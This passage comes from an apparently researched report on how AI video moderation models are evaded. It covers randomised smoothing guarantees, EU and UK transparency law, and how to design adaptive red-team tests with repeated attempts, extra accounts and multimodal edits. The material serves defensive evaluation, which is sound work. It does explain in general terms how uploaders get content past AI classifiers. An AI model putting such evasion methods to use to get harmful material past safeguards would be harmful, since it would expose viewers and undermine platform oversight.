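where S selects the frames, d cleans them, g encodes and compresses them, and h is the language model. Cleaning comes after sampling, so it cannot bring back an event that the sampled frames left out. It comes before compression, so it cannot stop a detail from disappearing there, and it has no control over how much weight the language model gives to what remains. When Zhu and colleagues tested models without the compression stage, they confirmed that compression was discarding evidence that had been present in the sampled frames.

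The choice of defence accounted for 3.1 percent of the variation in results, and the choice of model for 25.4 percent. More than half of the variation depended on particular combinations. A platform would probably gain more by changing how its model samples and compresses video than by choosing among these eleven defences. The models recovered sexual material much more often than violence or crime, probably because sexual material can usually be recognised from a single still picture.

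These tests used only violating videos, so the recovery rates don't measure how many permitted videos a defence would cause a model to flag. The tests also used general-purpose models, and a model trained for moderation might miss fewer violating videos before any defence is applied.

Sampling more frames directly addresses one of the causes. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) examined safety filters for AI-generated video and found that dense checks of individual frames caught harm that sparser sampling missed, but not harm that was apparent only in the movement from one frame to the next. To detect that kind of harm, a model needs to process the frames together and in order.

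The same paper proposed a defence that compares a clip with a copy whose frames are in a different order. Against a search that adapted to this defence, its ROC-AUC fell to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The experiment used an open-source reconstruction of a filter, not a live service, but the result is still a clear reason not to judge a defence only by alterations prepared before it existed.

Separate checks of the picture, sound and text are more useful when the combined model gives one of them too little weight. Models differ greatly in how they weigh the three. In one of the trustworthiness benchmark's tasks, models judged whether a text shown with a video was positive or negative. LiveCC-7B, a small open model, was right 84 percent of the time when the video's mood matched the text's and 50 percent when it was the opposite. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 97 to 95 percent.

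If any of three checks can flag a video, and their errors are independent, the combined false-positive rate is

f = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)(1 − f₃).

If each of the three checks wrongly flags 0.5 percent of permitted videos, together they would wrongly flag about 1.5 percent, or nearly 15,000 of every million. The same formula works for recall. If the picture check catches 70 percent of violations and the other two catch 40 percent each, the three together catch about 89 percent. The gain would be smaller if the checks tended to miss the same videos. For most violations, it would be safer to send the extra flagged videos to review than to remove them automatically.

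### Training on altered examples

Another defence is to include altered videos in the model's training data, with the same correct labels as the originals. The best recent evidence for this approach comes from driving footage. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open models on everyday and driving videos with simulated faults such as rain, fog, blur and poor exposure. Every model's accuracy was 7.8 to 11.4 percentage points lower than on the clean versions.

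The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, on about 31,000 questions about the altered videos. They tested it on 572 real driving videos, most of them recorded at night or in rain, snow or fog. Its accuracy rose from 76.7 to 81.1 percent, so it made about a fifth fewer mistakes. Some of the gain may have come from practice with the style of question, but it did carry over to real footage that the model had never trained on.

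Training too closely on simulated faults reduced accuracy on real footage. At one training setting, extending the training raised accuracy on simulated examples from 85.7 to 87.4 percent but lowered it on real footage from 77.8 to 75.0 percent, which was worse than with no extra training. A company that tested only on its own simulated videos would have recorded this as an improvement.

Simulated tests can also rank models wrongly. MiniCPM-V 4.5 did better than the similarly sized Cosmos-Reason2 in all four simulated driving conditions and worse in all four real ones. The real videos had different scenes and questions, so the realism of the weather may not be the only reason the ranking reversed. Platforms should therefore test moderation models on altered uploads they have actually received, including kinds of alteration absent from the training data.

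Weather doesn't change in response to a model's training, but an uploader whose altered video no longer gets through can try something else. The results from He and colleagues are therefore good evidence that training helps with poor footage, but only weak evidence about uploaders who adapt.

### What randomised smoothing guarantees

Testing can't show that a model will withstand alterations nobody tried, but randomised smoothing can, within a narrow limit. The system makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common label. A small deliberate change to the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so a label with a clear majority stays the same. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for the method.

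The formula, which *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) restates, is

R = (s/2)(z(p_A) − z(p_B)).

Here s is the noise level, p_A is a lower limit on the probability of the most common label, and p_B is an upper limit on the probability of any other label. The function z is the inverse normal function. For example, z(0.9) is about 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 in 90 percent of cases. If a change alters the N pixel values by amounts δ₁ to δ_N, the guarantee is that the label stays the same whenever

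√(δ₁² + … + δ_N²) < R.

If pixel values range from 0 to 1, and s = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then R is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32.

That may sound like a third of the brightness scale, but it is the limit for the whole input taken together. Twelve colour frames of 224 by 224 pixels contain 12 × 224 × 224 × 3 values, about 1.8 million. A change spread evenly over all of them can alter each by at most

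0.32 / √1,806,336 ≈ 0.00024,

which is about 0.06 of one brightness level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Ordinary video files with 256 levels cannot even store so small a change. Making every value one level brighter, which no viewer would notice, would exceed the limit more than 16 times over.

The same limit also allows a one-level change to about 6,700 of the 1.8 million values, or a change of about 82 levels to a single value. Unlike any ordinary test, the guarantee covers every change within the limit, including those nobody has thought of yet, so an uploader cannot get around it by trying more often.

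Most edits people make to videos far exceed the limit. If re-saving a file at lower quality shifted each value by two levels, the total change would be more than 30 times R. Cropping, captions and added logos usually change the picture much more than that. The guarantee does not cover sound, text or context, and it applies only to the values that reach the model. If an edit causes the system to sample different frames, the calculation for the original frames no longer applies.

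Smoothing guarantees that a decision is stable, even when the decision is wrong. If the model wrongly approves a violation by a large majority, it is guaranteed to approve every version within the limit too. A platform should therefore report certified recall, the share of all violations that the smoothed model flags and is guaranteed to keep flagging under any change up to a stated R. If the model flagged 80 percent of all violations but could certify only 50 percent of all violations at R = 0.32, its certified recall at that R would be 50 percent.

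A higher noise level would increase R if the majority stayed as large, but the majority usually shrinks. At s = 0.25, the noise already has a standard deviation of about 64 brightness levels, roughly a thousand times the evenly spread change it protects against. Such noise can easily hide small print or a distant weapon. *Smooth-Reduce* (Joshi, Pham and colleagues, 2022) extended smoothing to video classifiers and noted that large amounts of noise usually reduce accuracy significantly. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several studies that point to an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models.

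Smoothing also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to estimate p_A from repeated runs. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the lower limit on p_A at 99.9 percent confidence is about 0.87. With two possible labels, this reduces R from 0.32 to 0.28. If only 100 copies are run and 90 receive the same label, R falls to about 0.19. If the lower limit on p_A is below one half, the method gives no answer, and a platform could send the video to a reviewer.

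Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, write that smoothing normally takes tens or hundreds of thousands of copies, and calculate that a hundredth or a thousandth as many can be enough with little loss. At the price quoted for UNIVID, even 100 copies of every video would raise the cost per million videos from $180 to as much as $18,000, so smoothing would make more sense for a few difficult videos than for every upload.

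The same paper adapts the method to models that answer in sentences. A second model sorts each answer into one of two classes, such as harmful and harmless, and the system counts those classes as votes. If the second model is wrong at a rate ε, and q is the lower limit on the share of votes for the winning class, the corrected limit is

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

With q = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, p is about 0.94. Ignoring the second model's errors gives a lower figure, 0.9, so it is cautious in this case. But the calculation assumes that those errors occur at random. If the second model always got the same slang wrong, the votes could agree and the guarantee would be wrong.

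Seferis and colleagues applied the method to pictures designed to make a model produce harmful answers and kept the accompanying text fixed. The 2026 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* concludes that such guarantees best suit single components, and that certifying a whole system that combines several kinds of input and generates text remains difficult. In a cascade like TikTok's, a guarantee for the ranker would not help if an alteration caused the router to drop the video.

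## What EU and UK law asks platforms to show about automated moderation

Neither the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) nor Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to publish how well their moderation handles altered videos, although researchers can measure this. The DSA does require platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is, and the British act lets the regulator, Ofcom, recommend particular detection tools. A platform could probably comply with both laws even if determined uploaders could evade its model, although the largest platforms in the EU would have to provide more explanation.

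### The EU's duty to report accuracy

Article 15 of the DSA requires online services to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. They must also describe what the automation is for and any safeguards. Small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission, all other services have had to report at least once a year since 17 February 2024.

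Very large platforms must report twice a year and break down their accuracy figures by official EU language. The breakdown could reveal the weakness in languages other than English that Meta's employees described. These platforms must also assess the risks their services pose to society and pay for a yearly independent audit.

The early reports were hard to compare because each company chose its own format. The European Commission introduced common templates in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), and companies had to start collecting data for them on 1 July 2025. The first reports in the new format were due in early 2026.

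Error rates reported in a common format are comparable only if companies calculate them the same way. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), writing before the templates existed, pointed out that the DSA does not specify what "accuracy" means, which videos to measure it on or who decides the correct answer. They also warned that accuracy in its literal sense, the share of all decisions that are correct, is unsuitable when violations are rare.

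Suppose a platform receives a million videos, of which 5,000 are violations. Its model automatically removes 2,000 videos, 1,900 of them correctly. The model therefore misses 3,100 violations and wrongly removes 100 videos. With 3,200 mistakes in total, its literal accuracy is 99.7 percent, compared with 99.5 percent for a model that removed nothing.

### Why appeals reveal so little

A platform could instead count a decision as an error if it reverses the decision on appeal. Suppose the model removes 2,000 videos from different uploaders, 100 of them wrongly. Forty of those 100 uploaders appeal, and 30 win. Another 60 people appeal against correct removals and lose. The platform could report an error rate of 1.5 percent (30 reversals out of 2,000 removals) or 30 percent (30 reversals out of 100 appeals), but 5 percent of the removals were actually wrong.

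If w is the share of removals that are wrong, a the share of wrongly affected uploaders who appeal, and s the share of those appeals that succeed, the error rate per removal is

e = w × a × s.

In the example, this is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.75, or 1.5 percent. If the platform made its appeal form harder to find and half as many people appealed, the rate would fall to 0.75 percent even if the model made just as many mistakes. It would also fall if the platform rejected more justified appeals.

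The formula has no term for missed violations, because an uploader whose violating video stays up has nothing to appeal. Suppose uploaders now add 5,000 altered violations and the model misses all of them:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Literal accuracy | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| Removals reversed on appeal | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Removals that were wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Recall | 38% | 19% |

Recall halves, but both error rates based on removals stay the same. Having experts recheck every removal would correct the appeal-based figure but still not show the drop in recall, because the missed videos were never removed. To detect it, the platform would have to label a sample of the videos it left up, as in the router audit described earlier.

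User complaints about videos that stay up provide some evidence of missed violations, but only of those that someone noticed and reported. Members of a private group that shares violating videos may never report them.

### Reading a platform's figures

Meta publishes precision estimates separately from its DSA filings. These avoid the problem with appeals because people recheck the enforcement actions. But they measure only wrongful enforcement, and a single figure for all of Facebook cannot show how accurate the decisions on videos were.

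DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* tried to evaluate Meta's automated moderation from the company's disclosures but could not. It argues that counts of what an automated system did can't reveal its mistakes. The system logs wrongful and correct removals in the same way, and a person has to judge which are which.

Researchers at HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, found that DSA reports often presented decisions, complaints and automatic deletions as separate totals. If a platform reports that it removed two million videos and reversed 30,000 decisions, readers need to know how many of those reversals were of automated removals before they can calculate their error rate.

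The DSA also requires platforms to submit statements of reasons for their moderation decisions to a public database. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) used this database to check whether Instagram's disclosures were consistent with each other, treating discrepancies as possible signs of misreporting or poor governance. Such a comparison can reveal that a company has miscounted its removals, but not that it has missed violations, because a video that nobody acted on has no statement of reasons. A platform with very low recall could therefore still have perfectly consistent records.

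Independent audits could go further, because auditors can ask for internal test results and for the method behind a published percentage. Zornetta (2026) calls these audits one of the DSA's most significant innovations, because outsiders have long been unable to verify what platforms disclose. How much auditors learn about missed violations depends on whether they examine a sample of videos that stayed up.

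### Britain's proactive technology criteria

The DSA forbids governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything users post. British law has no such ban. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that many services use more "proactive technology", meaning automated tools that look for illegal or harmful material whether or not a user has reported it.

Ofcom proposed hash matching for terrorist material and for intimate images shared without consent. It also proposed that certain larger or riskier services check whether suitable tools exist to detect new child sexual abuse material, grooming, fraud and the encouragement of suicide, and use them if so. Services that already had such tools would have to check them against Ofcom's criteria. A similar proposal covered material that is legal but harmful to children.

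Ofcom said the criteria would ensure that the technology was "sufficiently accurate, effective and lacking in bias". Graham Smith, a lawyer who specialises in internet regulation, examined them in Society for Computers and Law's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* (2025). A provider would have to evaluate its tool with appropriate performance measures and strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall". In doing so, it would have to consider:

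- the risk of the harm on its service, and any information about how common the material is;
- the share of detected items that are false positives;
- how well its other checks identify false positives; and
- for child abuse material and grooming, the importance of not sending false reports to the police.

Three of the four concern false positives, and none concerns deliberate evasion. The provider would not have to reach any particular recall, and Ofcom did not set a numerical limit for bias. A provider could compare its error rates across languages or groups of users, but it would have to decide how large a difference was acceptable.

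A detection would give the provider "reason to suspect" a violation, so it would have to review the item. People would have to review only "an appropriate proportion" of detections, starting with those most likely to be wrong. Smith concluded that a second automated system could apparently review the rest.

### The objections and Ofcom's reply

Smith mainly objected that users could not predict how the rules would affect them. Suppose two similar services each receive 1,000 violations. One catches 900 and wrongly flags 2,000 permitted posts, while the other catches 500 and wrongly flags 50. Both could say they had considered all four factors and found an appropriate balance, although permitted posts would be 40 times as likely to be flagged on the first service. If human reviewers on the first service checked a tenth of all flags, they could correct at most 290 of the 2,000 mistakes.

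He argued that human rights law requires rules on speech to be clear enough for people to foresee their effects. He added that a court could hardly judge whether an interference with speech was proportionate if nobody had said how many mistakes were acceptable. He also warned that automated tools lack information from outside the platform that can determine whether a post is illegal. HarmVideoBench's third-level questions exposed a similar weakness in video models.

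Open Rights Group (2025), which campaigns on privacy and free expression, also raised privacy concerns, noting that the proposals would affect file-storage and file-sharing services. People use these for private documents and family videos as well as material they want to publish, so a false positive could lead a stranger to examine a private file. In its response to Ofcom's work plan, the Foundation for Information Policy Research (FIPR, 2026), a British think tank, asked for regular independent audits of whether the measures and the criteria for judging them were accurate, robust and fair, because it did not want to leave assessment to industry alone.

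Ofcom acknowledged that its flexible approach "could lead to significant variation" in the effect on free expression, but considered the interference proportionate given the severity of the harms and the safeguards in its codes. It also said a provider could conclude that a tool did not meet the criteria if false positives were consistently high and could not be reduced. This partly addresses the concern about wrongful removals, but each provider still decides what level of false positives is too high.

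### What Ofcom decided in November 2026

Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 16 November, adopted only part of the 2025 package. Certain services should use technology that can detect previously unidentified child sexual abuse images. According to LBC's *Users who generate, upload or share child sexual abuse material*, these services include all file-sharing services and the largest social media platforms. More services, including pornography sites, should use hash matching for known child abuse material, and some should use it for terrorist material. Ofcom expects the measures to take effect in early 2027 if Parliament approves them. It had already brought forward its decision on hash matching for intimate images.

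Ofcom postponed proactive technology measures for a broader range of harms and plans a new consultation in spring 2027. Society for Computers and Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* reports that the regulator wants to go beyond asking platforms to consider whether tools might be suitable, and may direct certain services to use specific technologies it considers effective. This would meet part of Smith's objection, because platforms would have less freedom to interpret the rules, but it would also make Ofcom responsible for showing that the technologies work.

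Ofcom dropped a proposal to require that human moderators be available whenever a service offered livestreaming. It was uncertain whether the measure would be effective, according to LBC's *Ofcom scraps plans to require platforms to have human moderators for livestreams*. The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, called the decision "astonishing". Ofcom kept a requirement that viewers be able to report imminent physical harm on a livestream, which does little if nobody is available to act on the reports. It acknowledged that more would be needed.

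### Complying while the model fails

In the EU, a platform below the threshold for very large platforms could meet its reporting duty by publishing an accurate error rate calculated from its removals. In the earlier example, that rate could stay at 1.5 percent while the platform missed thousands of altered violating videos.

A very large platform would find evasion harder to ignore, because Article 34 of the DSA requires its risk assessment to consider intentional manipulation of the service, including automated exploitation. The platform must then take reasonable and effective measures against the risks it finds. An auditor or the Commission could ask how it knows that its moderation withstands evasion. The DSA does not require an adaptive test or a minimum recall, so the platform could answer with a good result on a fixed set of videos. The auditor or the Commission would then have to decide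 whether that was enough.

UK law gives platforms more definite protection. A provider that follows every relevant measure in a code counts as having complied with the corresponding duty, according to a UK government memorandum on the codes. If the measure is to use hash matching, a provider could follow it and still miss heavily altered copies, as Facebook did after the Christchurch attack. Under the criteria Ofcom proposed in 2025, a provider could also comply without testing its tool for detecting new material against people who adapt to evade it. China's regulator, by contrast, fined Kuaishou partly for failing to stop illegal streams immediately.

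Ofcom's early enforcement has focused on whether services have the technology. In November 2026 Ofcom (2026) reported that it had been checking whether services used hash matching for intimate images and had opened two investigations, and that several services had introduced the technology. It gave no figures for how many altered copies the new systems caught. Checking for the technology is a sensible start because a service without hash matching cannot block even an unaltered copy.

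Ofcom has a separate power to order a service to use accredited technology against terrorism or child sexual abuse material, which may lead to stricter accuracy standards. In May 2026 it advised the government on minimum standards for such tools. It supported accreditation based on audits and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). Auditors could reject a tool whose developer had never tested it on altered material. But if the developer had tested only a few familiar alterations, auditors relying on those results would not learn how the tool handled any others.

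## A test of reliability against people who adapt

Neither EU nor British law requires an adaptive test, but guidance from neighbouring fields covers most of what such a test would need. Researchers who study how to fool image classifiers have written rules for fair tests, AI safety researchers have worked out how to measure the effort it takes to get past a chatbot's safeguards, and makers of fingerprint and face scanners already submit their products to independent laboratories for testing.

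The test would measure how the rate of successful evasion rises with effort. A system that catches 95 percent of violations at the first attempt may miss a third of them once someone has spent two working days trying to evade it, and a test that stops at the first attempt cannot measure this change.

### A claim that a test could refute

The claim "our moderation withstands evasion" cannot be tested without a threat model, which states the goals, knowledge and abilities of the people the moderation is supposed to stop. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask anyone who proposes a defence to provide one. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly advises developers to turn each line of their usage policy into a requirement and to name the people and assumptions it covers.

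A usable claim for a video platform might be that an uploader will get a video of graphic violence past the system less than 20 percent of the time if they know only the public rules, see only whether a video stays up, and spend up to four hours trying. The platform should write down this claim, including the 20 percent threshold, before the test starts.

Test results depend heavily on what the testers know about the system. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call an attack "black-box" if the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and observe the response, and "white-box" if the attacker knows the whole system. Most uploaders have close to black-box access. Former employees know more, as does anyone who has read the papers in which ByteDance and Kuaishou describe their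 models. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the design will become known.

A platform could therefore use two groups of testers. Outsiders would get the public rules and the system's decisions, while informed testers would also get the documentation and the model's scores. If outsiders evaded the system 14 percent of the time and informed testers 60 percent, most of its protection would depend on nobody finding out how it works.

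The threat model also has to define what testers may do. They should be allowed to change picture, sound and text together, because Vassilev and colleagues warn that defences designed for changes to one kind of input are unlikely to work when several change at once. They would not be allowed to bribe reviewers, break into company computers or use other people's accounts.

### Freezing the system and checking the videos

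The platform then fixes the threshold at the value it uses in production. If it removed videos above a score of 0.9 in everyday use but above 0.7 during the test, the measured recall would overstate the protection viewers get. The model version, policy wording, number of frames, hash lists and staffing of the review queue should also match production. If engineers closed each hole as testers found it, the early and late attempts would test different systems. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a worked design for AI assistants, suggests measuring the benefit of fast repairs in a separate exercise.

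Human reviewers must check whether each altered video still breaks the rules, because an edit can get a video past the system by removing the violation, which is a success for moderation. Suppose testers submit 100 altered videos and 30 get through. Reviewers find that 20 of the 100 no longer break any rule, including 12 of the 30 that got through. The system therefore missed 18 of 80 real violations, a miss rate of 22.5 percent rather than 30 percent. Reviewers have to check the blocked videos as well as the approved ones to know the total number of real violations.

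Two reviewers should judge each video without knowing what the system decided, and a third should settle disagreements. They should watch it once at normal speed with the sound on, as a viewer would. If they find the violation only by stepping through the frames, the edit has probably hidden it from viewers too. The platform should count these cases separately.

Testers should submit videos to the whole system, from hash matching to final removal, because a violation can slip through at any stage. They can use an isolated copy of the platform so that the public never sees the videos. For every video that gets through, the log should record which stage failed to catch it. This exercise cannot measure how much the first stage drops in ordinary use or how the system handles a flood of videos. An audit of dropped traffic would measure the first, and a load test the second.

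### Giving testers time to learn

Carlini and colleagues consider tests against attackers who don't adapt to be "of very limited utility", partly because random tests can miss rare failures. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure. Someone who deliberately searches for a failure may find one quickly.

In the design by Clymer and colleagues, each tester gets a set of harmful requests, and a curve shows how many the assistant fulfils as the tester spends more hours. The same design works for video. Suppose 20 testers each receive five violating videos and can spend up to 16 hours on each video. They submit a version, see the decision, revise it and resubmit. The platform records the time of the first confirmed success. Assignments that end without a success stay in the results, because averaging only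 the successful attempts would make evasion look quicker and easier than it is.

The outcome can depend on who the testers are. Clymer and colleagues want them to be more competent on average than the people they stand in for, with comparable resources and good reasons to try hard. A platform could motivate them with a bonus for each confirmed success. Its own moderators know the rules best, but they may overlook the same things as the engineers they work with, so some testers should come from outside. Testers also need to speak the languages the test covers.

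Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *EvoHarmBench* that, under adaptive testing on text posts, evasion succeeded on average 80.3 percent of the time against leading language models and 91.2 percent against smaller ones. Evasion rates for video must be measured separately. Sound and pictures give a moderation system more evidence than text alone, but uploaders can also alter them to evade detection.

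### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose someone submits 300 violating videos, once each, and the system catches them all. Its true miss rate p could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1 percent. With any higher miss rate, at least one video would have got through more than 95 percent of the time. A common shortcut, the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the number of trials. If there had been three misses in the 300 trials, the upper bound would be about 2.6 percent.

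On a platform with 5,000 violations in every million uploads, a miss rate of 1 percent would leave 50 of them undetected.

The bound applies only to the kind of video tested. A test on 300 videos of street fights with English speech gives no bound for videos of drug sales in Swahili, or for street-fight videos that someone has altered. To get the same bound for every combination of six harms and five languages, a platform would need 9,000 confirmed violations, 300 for each of the 30 combinations, and its system would have to catch all of them.

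It is easy to choose test videos that are not independent. If the 300 videos were ten edits each of 30 originals, and the system always treated all ten edits of an original alike, the test would have only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound would be about 9.5 percent. Using more originals with fewer edits of each usually gives more information for the same effort.

### Repeated attempts and account limits

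An uploader whose video is blocked can try again. If the system misses each attempt with an independent probability m, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − m)^k.

With m at 5 percent, the chance that at least one attempt gets through the same model is 14 percent for three attempts and 64 percent for 20. A platform that suspends an account after three blocked violations could therefore reduce evasion more than a better model would, provided that the uploader can't open another account. Seven accounts with three attempts each would raise the chance to 66 percent.

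The same arithmetic applies to biometric scanners. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), published by the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login technology, records that a 2017 draft capped attempts at five. The cap is simple to enforce on a phone because a thief has only that one phone to unlock. On a video platform, people can get more attempts by opening new accounts, so a cap is effective only to the extent that opening an account requires time, money or identity checks.

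Suspending testers' accounts during the trial would waste their time and make the results erratic. Clymer and colleagues propose instead telling testers when the system would have banned them and adding time to their score. To determine how much time to add, a separate team measures how long it takes to get a working replacement account. Suppose a tester spends 15 minutes on each attempt and succeeds on the 20th, after five hours of work. If every third blocked attempt leads to a ban, the tester would have lost six accounts. At four hours for each replacement, the evasion would take 29 hours in total, which might be enough to put off a casual uploader.

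The 64 percent is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent. The system may make the same decision about the same video every time. If it always missed one video in 20 and always caught the other 19, its miss rate would be 5 percent, but resubmitting a caught video unchanged 20 times would not get it through.

Learning has the opposite effect. Suppose a tester's chance of success starts at 5 percent and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, reaching 24 percent on the 20th. The tester then has a 17 percent chance of at least one success after three attempts and a 96 percent chance after 20. The two cases have the same first-attempt miss rate but very different outcomes, so a platform has to measure how the chance of at least one success changes over repeated attempts and can't calculate it from a static test.

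Once one person finds a weakness, others can copy the method with almost no effort, so the testers' average effort no longer reflects how much effort uploaders need. The platform should therefore report how long it takes to close a weakness after the first success, as well as how hard the weakness was to find.

### Counting wrongful removals

Like HarmVideoBench, a test made up only of violations cannot measure wrongful removals. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring competing properties at the same time and plotting them together. They note that nobody can simply call a new version an improvement if it is better on one measure and worse on another.

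Suppose engineers respond to a test with a change that cuts the four-hour success rate from 28 to 14 percent but raises wrongful removals from 8 to 40 per 10,000 permitted videos. With a million uploads a day, wrongful removals would rise from about 800 to about 4,000 daily. The change might be worth making to catch recruitment by violent extremists but not to catch tobacco advertising. The platform needs both the success rate and the wrongful removal rate to make that choice sensibly.

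Measuring the rate of wrongful removals on ordinary uploads takes fairly little reviewing. The platform runs the frozen system on a random sample of, say, 10,000 uploads, and reviewers check only the ones it removes. They don't need to check the rest, because violations are so rare that the number of permitted videos is close to the sample size. Zero wrongful removals in 3,000 permitted videos would put the upper bound on the rate at about 0.1 percent, by the rule of three.

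A second sample should contain permitted videos that are easy to mistake for violations, such as news reports, documentaries and video game footage. It should also include harmless videos edited in the same ways as the testers' videos that evaded moderation, to show whether engineers have blocked those evasions by treating the edit itself as suspicious.

The FIDO Alliance also limits wrongful rejections, and in 2020 it raised the limit from 3 to 5 percent. Someone whose fingerprint is wrongly rejected can press the sensor again a second later. Automatic removal at the same error rate would be intolerable, because it would wrongly take down nearly 50,000 videos in every million uploads.

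### A table that a platform could publish

The figures below are invented. For each column, the system judged 300 recent violations, each submitted once. Twenty outside testers worked on five videos each, and reviewers checked every video the system removed from a sample of 10,000 permitted ones. Brackets show 95 percent ranges.

| | Graphic violence, English | Graphic violence, Swahili | Drug sales, English |
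|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on a single attempt | 95% (92–97) | 88% (84–91) | 80% (75–84) |
| Testers' success within 1 hour | 6% (2–16) | 12% (6–24) | 20% (11–33) |
| Within 4 hours | 14% (7–26) | 28% (17–42) | 42% (29–56) |
| Within 16 hours | 30% (19–44) | 50% (37–63) | 66% (52–78) |
| Median views before removal | 150 (90–260) | 400 (240–700) | 900 (600–1,400) |
| Most views for one video | 21,000 | 64,000 | 90,000 |
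| Wrongful removals per 10,000 permitted videos | 8 (3–16) | 20 (12–31) | 15 (8–25) |

The ranges for testers' success are wide because one tester's five assignments tend to turn out alike. If the correlation between them is 0.25, the variance is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.25 = 2 times what it would be for independent assignments. 100 assignments then give about as much information as 50 independent ones. Adding testers narrows the ranges more than giving each tester more videos does.

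The claim about graphic violence was that outsiders would succeed less than 20 percent of the time within four hours. The measured English rate is 14 percent, but the data are compatible with rates of up to 26 percent, so the test hasn't established the claim. If the rate stayed at 14 percent, bringing the top of the range below 20 percent would take around 350 assignments, or 70 testers. Single-attempt recall is clearly lower for Swahili than for English, but the four-hour ranges overlap enough that the apparent difference in evasion could be due to chance.

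The views have to be estimated because nobody watches videos on an isolated copy. If a missed video would have stayed up for six hours, and comparable uploads attract 200 views an hour, the estimate is 1,200 views. The platform would take the six hours from its records of how long user reports and later checks take to find similar violations. This is the least certain figure in the table, so the platform should publish the assumptions behind it.

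A single average over all kinds of evasion would hide the kinds that succeed most often. If five kinds succeeded 2 percent of the time and a sixth 60 percent, the average would be under 12 percent, and uploaders would soon settle on the sixth. The FIDO Alliance measures success separately for each class of fake presented to a scanner. A 2018 revision of its requirements set limits on the success rate of below 20 percent for most classes and below 50 percent for every class tested. A platform could do the same with its own limits, and let an auditor see the results for each kind of evasion.

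### Repeating the test after every change

A test result applies only to the version the testers faced. A new model may lose an ability that the old one had, and a new rule may turn thousands of permitted videos into violations that nobody has tested. Even if the platform changes nothing, more people keep trying to evade moderation. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer continue testing after launch and act before the estimated risk crosses the agreed limit. They use a month as a placeholder for how long a repair might take.

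Kuaishou retrains its moderation model every day, and no company could have 20 people spend days testing each update before release. The platform could match the size of the test to the size of the change. After every update, it would automatically rerun all the evasions testers had found so far, along with the sample of permitted videos. This part is a static test, so passing it shows only that old evasions haven't started working again. A few testers would then spend a day or so on the updated system, covering a week's updates together if necessary. The platform would repeat the full exercise, with some new testers, when it adopted a new model, changed a threshold or rewrote a rule.

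Comparing versions is hard because testers get better with practice. If testers' success rate rose from 20 to 26 percent after an update, the new model might be weaker or the testers might be more skilful. The platform can separate the two effects by keeping the old version running and randomly assigning testers' videos to one version or the other. A six-point difference could easily be due to chance with 300 independent assignments per version, but would be convincing with 1,000.

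### Illegal footage

In many countries, possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime whatever the purpose, so a platform can't give it to testers and ask them to alter it. Testers could instead use harmless clips that engineers have added to the hash list or configured the classifiers to treat as violations. These clips are a good test of matching, routing and removal, but not of whether a model recognises real abuse.

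To test recognition, an organisation that may lawfully hold this material, such as a national hotline or a police unit, could run the platform's frozen system on its own computers and send back only the counts. Its staff could also apply a fixed set of alterations to the files, if the law allows. The test would then be only partly adaptive, and that row should be marked as such in the published table. The same arrangement could work for terrorist footage in countries that restrict its possession.

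### Harm to the people who run the test

Watching violent or sexual footage for a living can harm people, and a tester who revises one video for 16 hours would see the same scene many times. Testers could use staged fights with actors and film-quality effects instead of real footage for much of the work on violence, as long as reviewers agree that the staged footage would break the rules if it were posted as real. A smaller number of single-attempt trials on real footage would show whether the system treats staged and real scenes alike.

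When testers have to use real footage, the software can show it small, in greyscale and without sound until someone needs the detail. Testers should be able to refuse whole categories without losing pay, work short shifts on the worst material and see a counsellor whom the platform pays but doesn't supervise. The reviewers who confirm violations need the same protections. These measures slow the test, so the budget should allow for the extra time.

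### Publishing results without helping evaders

A table like the one above doesn't describe how to evade moderation, but a drug dealer could use it to find the language the platform handles worst. The platform could give its auditor the full table at once and withhold the worst results from the public until it had fixed the problems and retested. A fixed deadline would keep the delay from becoming permanent. The AI Security Institute similarly recommends that AI developers share their full justification with relevant third parties, and says they could publish a redacted version.

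Secrecy has limited value. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Choosing frames at random for every upload would meet these conditions, but a fixed threshold would not because uploaders can gradually infer it from the decisions they get.

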